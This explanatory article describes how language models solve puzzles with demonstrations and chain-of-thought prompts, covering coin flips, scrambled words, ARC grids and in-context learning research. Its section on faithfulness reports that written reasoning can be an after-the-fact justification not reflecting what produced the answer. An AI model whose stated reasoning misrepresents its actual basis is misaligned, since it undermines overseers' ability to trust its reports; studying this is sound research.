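# Worked examples and chain-of-thought prompts for solving puzzles with language models

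## How a language model is given a puzzle

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often solve a puzzle it would otherwise get wrong if the text it receives includes a few solved puzzles or a request for the reasoning before the answer. Neither addition changes the model itself. Since 2020 researchers have tried these methods on coin flips, Sudoku, riddles, detective stories and much else, both to get more right answers and to find out whether language models reason. Puzzles suit the second purpose because most have a checkable solution.

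### One token at a time

A language model receives text, called a prompt, and answers by continuing it. The model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its neural network does arithmetic on lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Other numbers, called weights, determine how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. During training, the network predicts each word of a large body of text from the words before it, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction. The weights stay fixed after training. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) explains that the trained model produces one word at a time and adds each word to its own input before producing the next.

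The standard design, the transformer, passes its numbers through a fixed stack of layers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 96 layers. Each pass through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token, and the number of layers is the same however hard the puzzle is. A longer prompt gives the network more to process in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the way to get more steps is to write a token and feed it back in. A model that writes 500 tokens before its answer has made 500 passes in a row, and each token can carry a partial result, such as a running total, into the next pass.

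He and colleagues measured how much writing out intermediate results matters, using a puzzle in which each symbol stands for one of 60 rotations and the answer is the single rotation equivalent to the whole sequence. They trained small transformers from scratch. Those that learned to write the running result after every symbol solved sequences of all lengths up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give. Other models learned to answer at once, and could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

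A theorem by He and colleagues underlies these numbers. A single pass is equivalent to a circuit whose depth does not grow with the length of the input (complexity theorists call the class TC<sup>0</sup>). They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any such circuit can reach on it, and prove that a transformer cannot beat the ceiling if someone replaces its written steps with text unrelated to their content, however it learned the task. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that written steps let a transformer of fixed depth do computations in which each stage depends on the result of the one before. The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a handful of steps is not enough in general, and that the gain begins only when the number of steps grows in proportion to the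 input (their work is described in Quanta Magazine).

These results are about what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. Training may never produce that setting, and a small puzzle may be solvable in one forward pass anyway.

### Four ways to prompt one puzzle

The table gives four prompts for this puzzle: "A coin is heads up. Ana flips the coin. Ben does not flip the coin. Carla flips the coin. Is the coin still heads up?" The answer is yes. Each prompt is paired with a continuation that would count as a success. A demonstration is a solved example placed before the puzzle. The table uses only one to save space, but a real prompt would usually include several.

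| Format | Prompt | Successful continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The puzzle, then "The answer is" | "yes." |
| Few-shot | "A coin is heads up. Dev flips the coin. Ema does not flip the coin. Is the coin still heads up? The answer is no." Then the puzzle | "The answer is yes." |
| Few-shot with a chain of thought | The same demonstration, but before its answer come the words "Dev flipped the coin and Ema did not. That is one flip, so the coin is tails up." Then the puzzle | "Ana and Carla flipped the coin and Ben did not. That is two flips, so the coin is heads up. The answer is yes." |
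| Zero-shot with a request to reason | The puzzle, then "Let's think step by step." | Steps in whatever wording the model produces, then the answer |

A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, and a few-shot prompt contains a few. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The top two prompts produce direct answers, which have no such steps.

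*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the last format and tested all four on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model got 17.7% right zero-shot and 33.8% with eight demonstrations. It got 78.7% when asked to reason without demonstrations, and 93.0% with eight demonstrations that included reasoning. So most of the gain came from the written steps, and the demonstrations added a smaller amount. The zero-shot reasoning method needs two calls to the model. The first produces the reasoning, and the second feeds that reasoning back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that the model gives its answer in a form a grader can read. Demonstrations make the second call unnecessary because they also show the model how an answer should look.

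None of the four prompts trains the model. In fine-tuning, a common form of further training, developers update the weights using typically thousands of examples of a task, and the change lasts. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted in the 2,048 tokens it could process at once, but did not change its weights, so the next prompt starts from the same model. They used the term "in-context learning" for improvement that comes from the contents of the prompt, intending to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

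Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to write a long chain of thought without the request to reason that was used in 2022. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. This training changes the model's weights, but the model still responds to a puzzle by writing one token at a time. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, note that the published recipe for one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewards a correct answer in the right format, regardless of the content of the steps.

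### Kinds of puzzle, and how to score them

*Puzzle Solving using Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Giadikiaroglou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024), a survey, splits puzzles into two groups. A rule-based puzzle states its rules and goal in full. In Sudoku, for example, the solver must fill the grid so that no digit repeats in any row, column or block. The survey divides this group into deterministic puzzles, where a move always has the same result, and games with chance or hidden information, such as Minesweeper and poker. It calls the other group "rule-less". Examples include the riddle "What gets wetter the more it dries?" (a towel) and the puzzle of a man who stands in the rain without a hat or umbrella and does not get a single hair wet, presumably because he is bald. "Commonsense puzzle" is a more descriptive name for both, since each needs everyday knowledge or a reading of the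 wording that the text does not spell out, but the survey uses that label only for puzzles like the second. It also, oddly, groups programming puzzles with riddles as rule-less.

The boundary is not always clear. The survey discusses a collection of zebra puzzles (who lives in which house, given a list of clues) and knights-and-knaves puzzles under commonsense, although they supply everything the solver needs and are therefore rule-based by the definition above.

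For a rule-based puzzle, one can usually count the search space, which is the set of all candidate solutions before any clues are applied. If three runners finished a race in an unknown order, there are 6 candidates, and with ten runners there are 3,628,800. Researchers find it harder to judge the difficulty of a riddle, partly because they can't count its possible answers this way.

The scoring rule can affect a model's score as much as the prompt does. A grader can give credit only for a fully solved puzzle, or for each correct part. In one experiment that Giadikiaroglou and colleagues report, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, solved only 4 of 20 small crosswords but got 60% of the words right. Sudoku and zebra puzzles can also be graded by the full grid or by the cell. The two scores differ partly because a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. If a model fills each of 16 cells correctly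 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the grid only 44% of the time.

Multiple choice is easier than free text because the options shrink the search space and a guess is sometimes right. With free text, someone also has to decide which part of the output is the answer. Kojima and colleagues took the first item in the right format, so "probably 375 and 376" was scored as 375. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, their zero-shot score was 12.7% when the prompt ended "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% when it ended "The answer is". Guessing would score about 50%, so the lower score probably reflects the format of the replies more than the model's ability.

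### What would count as reasoning

In everyday use, reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another, which is roughly the definition in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The essay reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but still describes the scientific question as unsettled. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning more strictly, as a search in which the choice of the next step and the decision to stop both depend on what earlier steps found. It distinguishes reasoning from memorization, the near-exact reproduction of training text, and from comprehension, its term for getting the answer from learned associations without a search.

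All three can give the same right answer. Contamination, the presence of a test puzzle or a close copy in the training data, makes the difficulty worse because a puzzle meant to require search may then require only recall. Experiments on puzzles have mostly dealt with this by testing narrower questions: whether success carries over to larger or new puzzles, whether it survives rewording, whether the written steps are valid, and whether the answer depends on those steps.

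Carry-over is the most direct check against recall, since a model cannot have memorised the solution to a puzzle that a program has just generated. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on generated arithmetic word problems of up to 15 operations. Accuracy was 98.8% at 15 operations, 83.3% at 20 and 58.0% at 23, so the skill extended beyond the training range but weakened as the problems grew longer. Rewording a puzzle also tests for recall. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) treats consistent results under surface changes to a problem as a critical attribute of robust reasoning. If renaming the people in a coin-flip puzzle changes the answer, the model was relying on something other than the flips.

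A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The small transformers that solved rotation puzzles of every length knew only a notation in which each rotation is one token, and could not have solved the same puzzle in English. Conversely, a model that answers at once might handle any phrasing of a three-person coin puzzle and still fail with 200 people, because the limit on its sequential steps is the same however the puzzle is phrased.

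A chain is valid if each step follows from the puzzle and the steps before it. A program can check this line by line for the problems that Puduppully and colleagues used. On the hardest ones, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid chain. This is not limited to small models. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, cites a rate of 51.8% for invalid chains with correct answers on olympiad-level mathematics.

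The gap between carry-over and validity is even wider when the training data is deliberately damaged. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on solutions with 10% of the wording shuffled. It solved 60.1% of problems with 23 operations, about the same as the model trained on undamaged solutions, but none of its written solutions passed the check. A third model, trained on problems paired with solutions to other problems, answered nearly every problem of up to four operations correctly while writing out steps for a different problem, presumably because such a short calculation fits inside a single pass.

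That leaves dependence, which bears on faithfulness, the degree to which a written chain reflects what determined the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a perfectly consistent chain may be a justification after the fact, and that an experimenter can tell only by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted steps one at a time. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, removing a step changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. Most general-purpose models in the study scored close to zero on its combined measure of dependence. In one example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps to classify a review as negative, none of which was necessary.

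Larger interventions can remove an answer already written in the chain along with the reasoning. When He and colleagues erased the whole chain of several open reasoning models on competition mathematics, accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. With the first half of the chain kept, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 33.3% of one contest's problems right, and in 38.3% of them that first half already contained the answer. The experiment therefore establishes that the models read the final answer off the chain, but not that every step was needed.

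A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. If a model wrongly writes "Ben flipped the coin" and then counts three flips, its answer depends entirely on that false step. A model can also reason correctly and still give a wrong answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put Qwen3-32B under pressure to abandon correct answers. On three sets of questions, the chain of thought was still correct in 50–55% of the cases where the answer first became wrong. On arithmetic word problems the share was 32%, probably because the last line of the calculation is itself the answer, so the two are less likely to disagree.

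## Scrambled words and ARC grids: finding a rule from examples

In some puzzles the prompt never states the rule, so the solver has to find it from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues built five such puzzles to see whether GPT-3 could pick up an unfamiliar task from its prompt. In each one, the model receives a distorted English word and must restore it. The test words were the 10,000 most common English words of 5 to 14 letters.

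| Distortion | Example | No demonstrations | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Letters scrambled, except the first two and last two | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters cycled | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Letters scrambled, except the first and last | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
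| Letters reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Brown and colleagues ran the same puzzles on smaller versions of GPT-3, down to about a thousandth of its size. With 100 demonstrations, accuracy generally rose smoothly with model size. It rose more steeply at the largest sizes when the task was to remove inserted symbols, which was the only task where the largest model solved most of the puzzles. Larger models also gained more from additional demonstrations, but no model could reverse a word.

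These puzzles are harder for a language model than they look because it reads tokens, not letters. GPT-3's tokens averaged about 0.7 of a word, so to solve the puzzles it had to know how its tokens are spelled. The cycled and scrambled words also require some search, because no fixed formula turns the scrambled letters back into the answer.

Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 appears to learn the tasks from the prompt, since it mostly failed without demonstrations and its training text was unlikely to contain such strings. In the table, though, one example of a word with symbols in it raised accuracy from 8% to 45%. One example can hardly teach a network how to delete symbols, so it more likely showed the model which of its existing abilities to use. A hundred examples of reversal, about the simplest rule of the five, did not help. GPT-4 later did much better on a related puzzle. *Unnatural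 Error Correction*, a 2023 paper, found that it could restore scrambled sentences almost perfectly, although a whole sentence offers more clues than a single word.

### How demonstrations affect the network

The weights are the same with and without demonstrations, so any improvement must come from the way the network processes the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces one such process involving attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. Suppose a text contains "Ana Petrov" and later "Ana" again. At "Petrov", a head in an early layer records that the previous token was "Ana". At the second "Ana", a head in a later layer finds the position with that record and makes "Petrov" more likely as the next token. Olsson and colleagues called the later head an induction head. It works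 even on names that weren't in the training data, because it relies on the repetition rather than on stored facts.

In small transformers, removing these heads damaged in-context learning directly. In larger models, of up to 13 billion weights, the evidence was correlational, as induction heads formed during the same short stretch of training in which the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is quite different from solving a puzzle. Exact copying also cannot unscramble "lyinevitab", since "inevitably" appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads do a looser version of copying, matching tokens that are similar rather than identical. Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova later tested induction heads on pattern puzzles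 in two full-scale models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. Disabling induction heads that made up a small share of all heads lowered accuracy by up to about 32%.

Sang Michael Xie, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, described the same ability as a guess about which task produced the prompt. With a finite list of possible tasks, the formula is:

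p(answer | prompt) = Σ<sub>task</sub> p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The model weights the answer each task would give by how probable that task is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to how common the task was in training, multiplied by how probable the demonstrations are under that task. Suppose "remove the symbols" starts with a probability of 1%, and each demonstration is 50 times as likely under it as under the alternatives. One demonstration raises the probability to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. A few examples can therefore be enough to select a task the model learned in training, though they are far too few to teach it a new one.

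The evidence for this account comes from toy models. Xie and colleagues generated artificial text from a mixture of hidden processes, which they called concepts, and trained small networks on it. The networks learned from demonstrations although nobody had trained them to. They failed when the training text came from a single concept or when the demonstrations followed a concept outside the mixture. If large models worked in exactly this way, they could never learn a truly new rule from a prompt. It is hard to say whether they can, because their training text contains so many tasks that almost any rule may be a variation on one of them. Demonstrations with wrong labels often still help, which supports the account.

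Two groups found what looks like a representation of the selected task inside full-scale models. Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested models of 2.8 to 30 billion weights on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They took the list of numbers that a middle layer produced after the demonstrations and inserted it into a run with no demonstrations. The model then did the task with about 80–90% of its usual few-shot accuracy. When the prompt demonstrated one task and the inserted numbers came from another, the model did the task the numbers came from. Eric Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar signal to a few attention heads in models of up to 70 billion weights.

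This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the numbers and the behaviour changed accordingly. But most of the tasks had one-word answers, and a single list of numbers may not be able to hold a rule with several parts. The evidence also weakens the claim for induction heads. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled both kinds of head in 12 models and found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the heads that carry function vectors, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

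A further account compares in-context learning to training itself. In gradient descent, the procedure behind most training, each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can produce the result of such a step without changing any weights. Suppose each demonstration pairs a list of numbers x<sub>i</sub> with an answer y<sub>i</sub>, and the hidden rule multiplies the list by unknown coefficients and adds up the results. If the coefficients start at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η sets them to η Σ y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>. The prediction for a new input x is then:

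prediction = η Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> · x)

A simplified attention head does the same calculation. It measures the similarity between the new input and each demonstration (the term in brackets), then adds up the demonstrations' answers, weighted by that similarity. Small transformers trained on such problems learned this solution without having it built in. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) extends the toy model to written reasoning by letting the network refine its estimate over several steps. More demonstrations make the error fall faster, but the variety of tasks in training determines whether the refinement is stable and how many steps are best.

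It is doubtful that large language models do anything similar. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA 7B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found that the order of the demonstrations affected the two differently. The Bayesian account may well be compatible with any of the others, because it describes what the network computes without specifying which parts compute it.

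### A small grid puzzle

The computer scientist François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so knowing the rule of one is of little use for the next. A language model usually receives the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same type, with 0 for black:

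```
            Input      Output

First       2 0 0      0 0 2
pair        0 0 0      0 0 0
            0 0 0      0 0 0

Second      0 0 0      0 0 0
pair        5 0 0      0 0 5
            0 0 3      3 0 0

Test        0 4 0        ?
            7 0 0
            0 0 6
```

The first pair fits at least three rules: mirror the grid from left to right, rotate it a quarter turn clockwise, or shift everything two columns to the right, wrapping around at the edge. The second pair rules out rotation, which would move its 5 to the middle of the top row, and shifting, which would move its 3 to the middle of the bottom row. Mirroring fits both pairs, so the answer has rows 0 4 0, 0 0 7 and 6 0 0.

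"Swap the first and last columns" also fits and gives the same answer. The two rules differ only on wider grids, so a correct grid does not prove that the solver found the rule the designer intended.

### From 0% to 98.5%

Early models solved few ARC puzzles through prompting alone. Chollet reported in December 2024 that GPT-3 had scored 0% on ARC and that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, had reached 5%. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Suvir Mirchandani, Fei Xia and colleagues (2023) reported that an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family did somewhat better, solving 85 of the 800 public puzzles. The model still solved some of them when the researchers replaced the digits with random tokens, so it was not relying entirely on familiar number patterns.

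Methods that add something to the prompt scored higher, such as writing a program for each puzzle. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, kept those that reproduced the demonstrations, and solved 50% of a public test set. The demonstrations therefore also served as a test for rejecting wrong rules. Search can also work without a language model. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program that looks for the shortest set of operations that explains the grids. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, in about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

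Another approach trains the network on the test puzzle itself. The system hides one demonstration, trains the model to predict it from the others, and repeats this with rotated and recoloured copies before answering the real question. ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that now runs the benchmark, reported that the best score in its competition that year rose from 33% to 55.5%, and the leading entries used this kind of training. The network does not need any prior training on English text. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the benchmark's grids with the test answers hidden. These results provide little evidence about in-context learning because the weights change for the test.

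Reasoning models brought the largest jump in scores. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles. Scores fell back to single digits on ARC-AGI-2 when it was released in March 2025. The winner of that year's competition, which limits entrants to modest hardware, scored 24% according to ARC Prize (2025).

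A year later, the competition's best entry scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes in detail another system near the top, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each write and test programs in a separate workspace, and another process inspects and revises their solutions. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Because the system combines program writing, search and a trained reasoning model, its score can't be attributed to the prompt.

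The table gives results for the strongest general-purpose models. The last column comes from Faisal, and the rest come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | ARC-AGI-3, notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
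| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October 2026) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Human scores on these puzzles vary. Two testers got 97% and 98% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1, but a separate study of 1,729 online workers, cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, found an average of 64% on the public evaluation set. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 2 to 10 members of the public attempted each puzzle and at least two solved it. This shows that the puzzles are solvable but gives little indication of what one person would score.

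ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, has no demonstrations. It places the model in a small game without stating the rules or the goal, so the model must produce its own examples by acting and watching what changes. Skill at the older puzzles does not guarantee success on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

The last two columns of the table differ in what stays in the prompt from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chose to keep, while the alternative preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six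 levels once its earlier reasoning stayed available. The weights were the same in both cases, so this is an unusually clear example of how much a model's performance can depend on its prompt.

Language models may owe some of their high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 to familiarity with the format and the common types of rule. The scored puzzles are private, but hundreds of public ones have circulated for years. In its 2025 analysis, ARC Prize noted that a Gemini model had used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention colours. Such familiarity helps less than having seen the test puzzle, and it cannot supply the answer to a new one. But the models are no longer new to ARC, and testing beginners was part of the original idea.

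### The intended rule or a shortcut

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and the cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell, introduced a set of simpler puzzles to test whether models grasp the ideas behind such grids. It has 16 groups of ten puzzles, each built around one concept, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Someone who understands the concept should solve most of the puzzles in a group, while a solver with a lucky trick would probably solve only a few. In a follow-up study by Mitchell and her colleagues the same year, people got 91% right, while GPT-4 got 33% even with a detailed prompt that included a solved example.

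By 2025 the best models matched people on these grids, at least when they received them as text. Claas Beger and colleagues, again including Mitchell, therefore asked models such as o3 for the rule as well as the output in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). The models' outputs were about as accurate as people's, but their stated rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did and relied more on surface features, such as the numbers that stood for colours. When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of their stated rules were right and they failed to apply them correctly.

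So output accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images. But the method has a weakness, because a stated rule may not be the rule that produced the grid, a problem that affects people too. Nothing in the puzzle rules out a shortcut that fits every demonstration, so using one isn't exactly an error until a new variation separates it from the intended rule, as a wider grid would in the mirror example. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are more complex, which gives a wrong rule more chances to fail, so the scores of late 2026 make it unlikely that crude shortcuts explain most successes today, though they cannot show how often the rule was the intended one.

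### When writing out the reasoning lowers accuracy

Several experiments found that a chain of thought made results worse on these puzzles, although it seems well suited to them, since a model could state a rule, check it and apply it. The largest, *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models on nine sets of puzzles with 8,594 items in total. Some were ARC grids. In others, the model had to translate between English and an artificial language, or find the function that turns one list of numbers into another. The models had to either answer at once or write their reasoning first. Both conditions used the same demonstrations, which showed inputs and outputs but no reasoning.

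Direct answering beat chain-of-thought prompting by 5.1 percentage points, a relative gain of 20%, which implies averages of about 30% and 25%. More elaborate prompts did worse still. ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, scored about 22%, and Tree of Thoughts, which considers several lines of reasoning, scored about 20%. The loss from reasoning was greatest on grids and other symbolic puzzles. It also grew with the number of demonstrations on the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues varied that number, from 3 to 15. The larger models sometimes did equally well with and without reasoning.

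One possible cause is that written reasoning increases the distance between the demonstrations and the answer, which could weaken whatever process picks up the pattern directly. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. When they moved the model's reasoning before the demonstrations, accuracy recovered substantially, though not to the level of direct answering. Distance is only part of the explanation, because on two of the datasets models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning about the puzzle.

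The rest seems to come from wrong rules. When Zheng and colleagues tested the two stages separately, models were worse at finding a rule from the demonstrations than at applying a rule they were given. On one set of translation puzzles, models both found and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet they got 16.7% of the answers right with a chain of thought. In many cases, then, the model stated a wrong rule but gave the right answer. Zheng and colleagues propose that the model also picks up the pattern without stating it, as when it answers directly, and that stating a wrong rule interferes. This would fit the experiments with task vectors, in which a layer's numbers carried a task that the model never put into words. But the evidence is indirect, because they did not look inside their models. They credited a success to the unstated pattern when the model also got the item right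 by answering directly.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2024) took tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate or explain themselves, and tested whether models do too. In one task, the solver sees strings of letters generated by a hidden grammar and has to judge whether new strings obey it. People often become good at this without being able to say how. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when answering directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought. On a subset of the items, the reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7%, against 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly.

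In another of their tasks, models had to learn the labels of ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label for most of the vehicles, while each vehicle's licence plate identified it exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds when answering directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought. In its reasoning, the model kept returning to the general rule, although the task required remembering the exceptions. Liu and colleagues tested three further tasks on which deliberation harms people and found no comparable harm to models. They attribute this to differences between models and people, such as that a model can access the whole prompt and does not strain its memory as a person would.

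Both studies mostly used models that developers had not trained to reason at length, but Zheng and colleagues also made a smaller comparison with reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% on three datasets. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, averaged 26.5% when it answered directly, using about a thirteenth as many tokens. On the small ARC-like grids, o1-mini did slightly better than any model that answered directly, solving 45 of 149 puzzles compared with 41 for the best of them. Long reasoning thus removed the disadvantage in some cases, but it took many more tokens.

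In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger deficit. They showed models short records of play from altered versions of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game, and asked for the rules. In the chess version, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90% of the ordinary rules. On one of the unusual chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored less than 25%.

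Jin and colleagues explain the loss with a simple model of error. If e<sub>k</sub> is the distance between the model's belief and the truth after k steps, then:

e<sub>k</sub> = (1 − γα) e<sub>k−1</sub> − γε

Here α measures how relevant the step's sub-question is, ε is the random error in answering it, and γ is how far the model shifts its belief in response. A relevant question shrinks the old error, a misleading one (negative α) enlarges it, and every step adds some noise. They conclude that there is an ideal length of reasoning, beyond which more steps increase the error. With constant values and relevant questions, though, the shrinking and the noise alone usually make the error level off. The predicted rise depends on a further term for variation in the quality of the questions.

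The comparison between models is also uneven. Three of the four reasoning models were small, including a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, while the ordinary models were among the largest of their time. Only the result for o3 is unaffected by this difference in size. In addition, GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own.

Evidence from newer models mostly points the other way. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules. Most did better when given only the rule than when given only 512 demonstrations, and they failed at inferring the rule, as in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. But GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning model of August 2025, scored 87.7% with the demonstrations and 83.7% with the stated rule. Results have changed most on ARC, which in early 2025 was among the puzzles where a chain of thought hurt performance most. As of March 2026, the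 latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without extended reasoning, but reasoning models now solve nearly all of it.

A likely reason is that a long chain lets a model recover from a wrong first guess. The models in the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues typically wrote 150 to 500 tokens, enough to state one rule and apply it. A reasoning model can try "rotate" on the second pair of grids, see it fail, and then try "mirror". This works only if the model can put the rule into words and check it against each demonstration. ARC rules fit that description much better than the hidden grammars do, so the success on ARC may not extend to the grammars. The steepest losses on the grammars come from GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, so they are weak evidence of whether current models would show similar losses.

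## Coin flips and last letters: the first chain-of-thought experiments

ARC puzzles are difficult because the solver has to discover the rule. In the puzzles researchers first used to test chains of thought, the rule is obvious and each step is easy. They are difficult for a language model only because they take several steps.

The method grew out of earlier work on arithmetic and computer programs. Models in 2021 could write realistic text and short programs, but they struggled to add long numbers or predict a program's output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering, which greatly improved accuracy. Scratchpads also helped models that saw only a few demonstrations and had no extra training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues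 (2022) then relied on demonstrations alone and wrote the steps in ordinary English.

### Two invented puzzles

Wei and colleagues experimented mostly with arithmetic and commonsense questions, but they also invented two puzzles. In the letter puzzle, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". They paired common first and last names at random, so the answers are unlikely to have appeared in training text. In the coin-flip puzzle, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up.

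The prompt for the letter puzzle contained four demonstrations. This is one of them, divided into its parts:

| Part | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Puzzle | Take the last letters of the words in "Elon Musk" and concatenate them. |
| Step for the first word | The last letter of "Elon" is "n". |
| Step for the second word | The last letter of "Musk" is "k". |
| Joining | Concatenating them is "nk". |
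| Answer | The answer is nk. |

For direct answering, the demonstrations had the same puzzles and answers but no steps. The coin prompt contained eight demonstrations with two people each. The steps were to name the people who flipped the coin, count the flips, note whether the count was odd or even, and work out which side was up.

The next table gives the percentage of puzzles that four Google models solved, first answering directly and then with a chain of thought. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights. All the demonstrations had two words or two people, so the rows for three and four words or people cover puzzles longer than any in the prompt.

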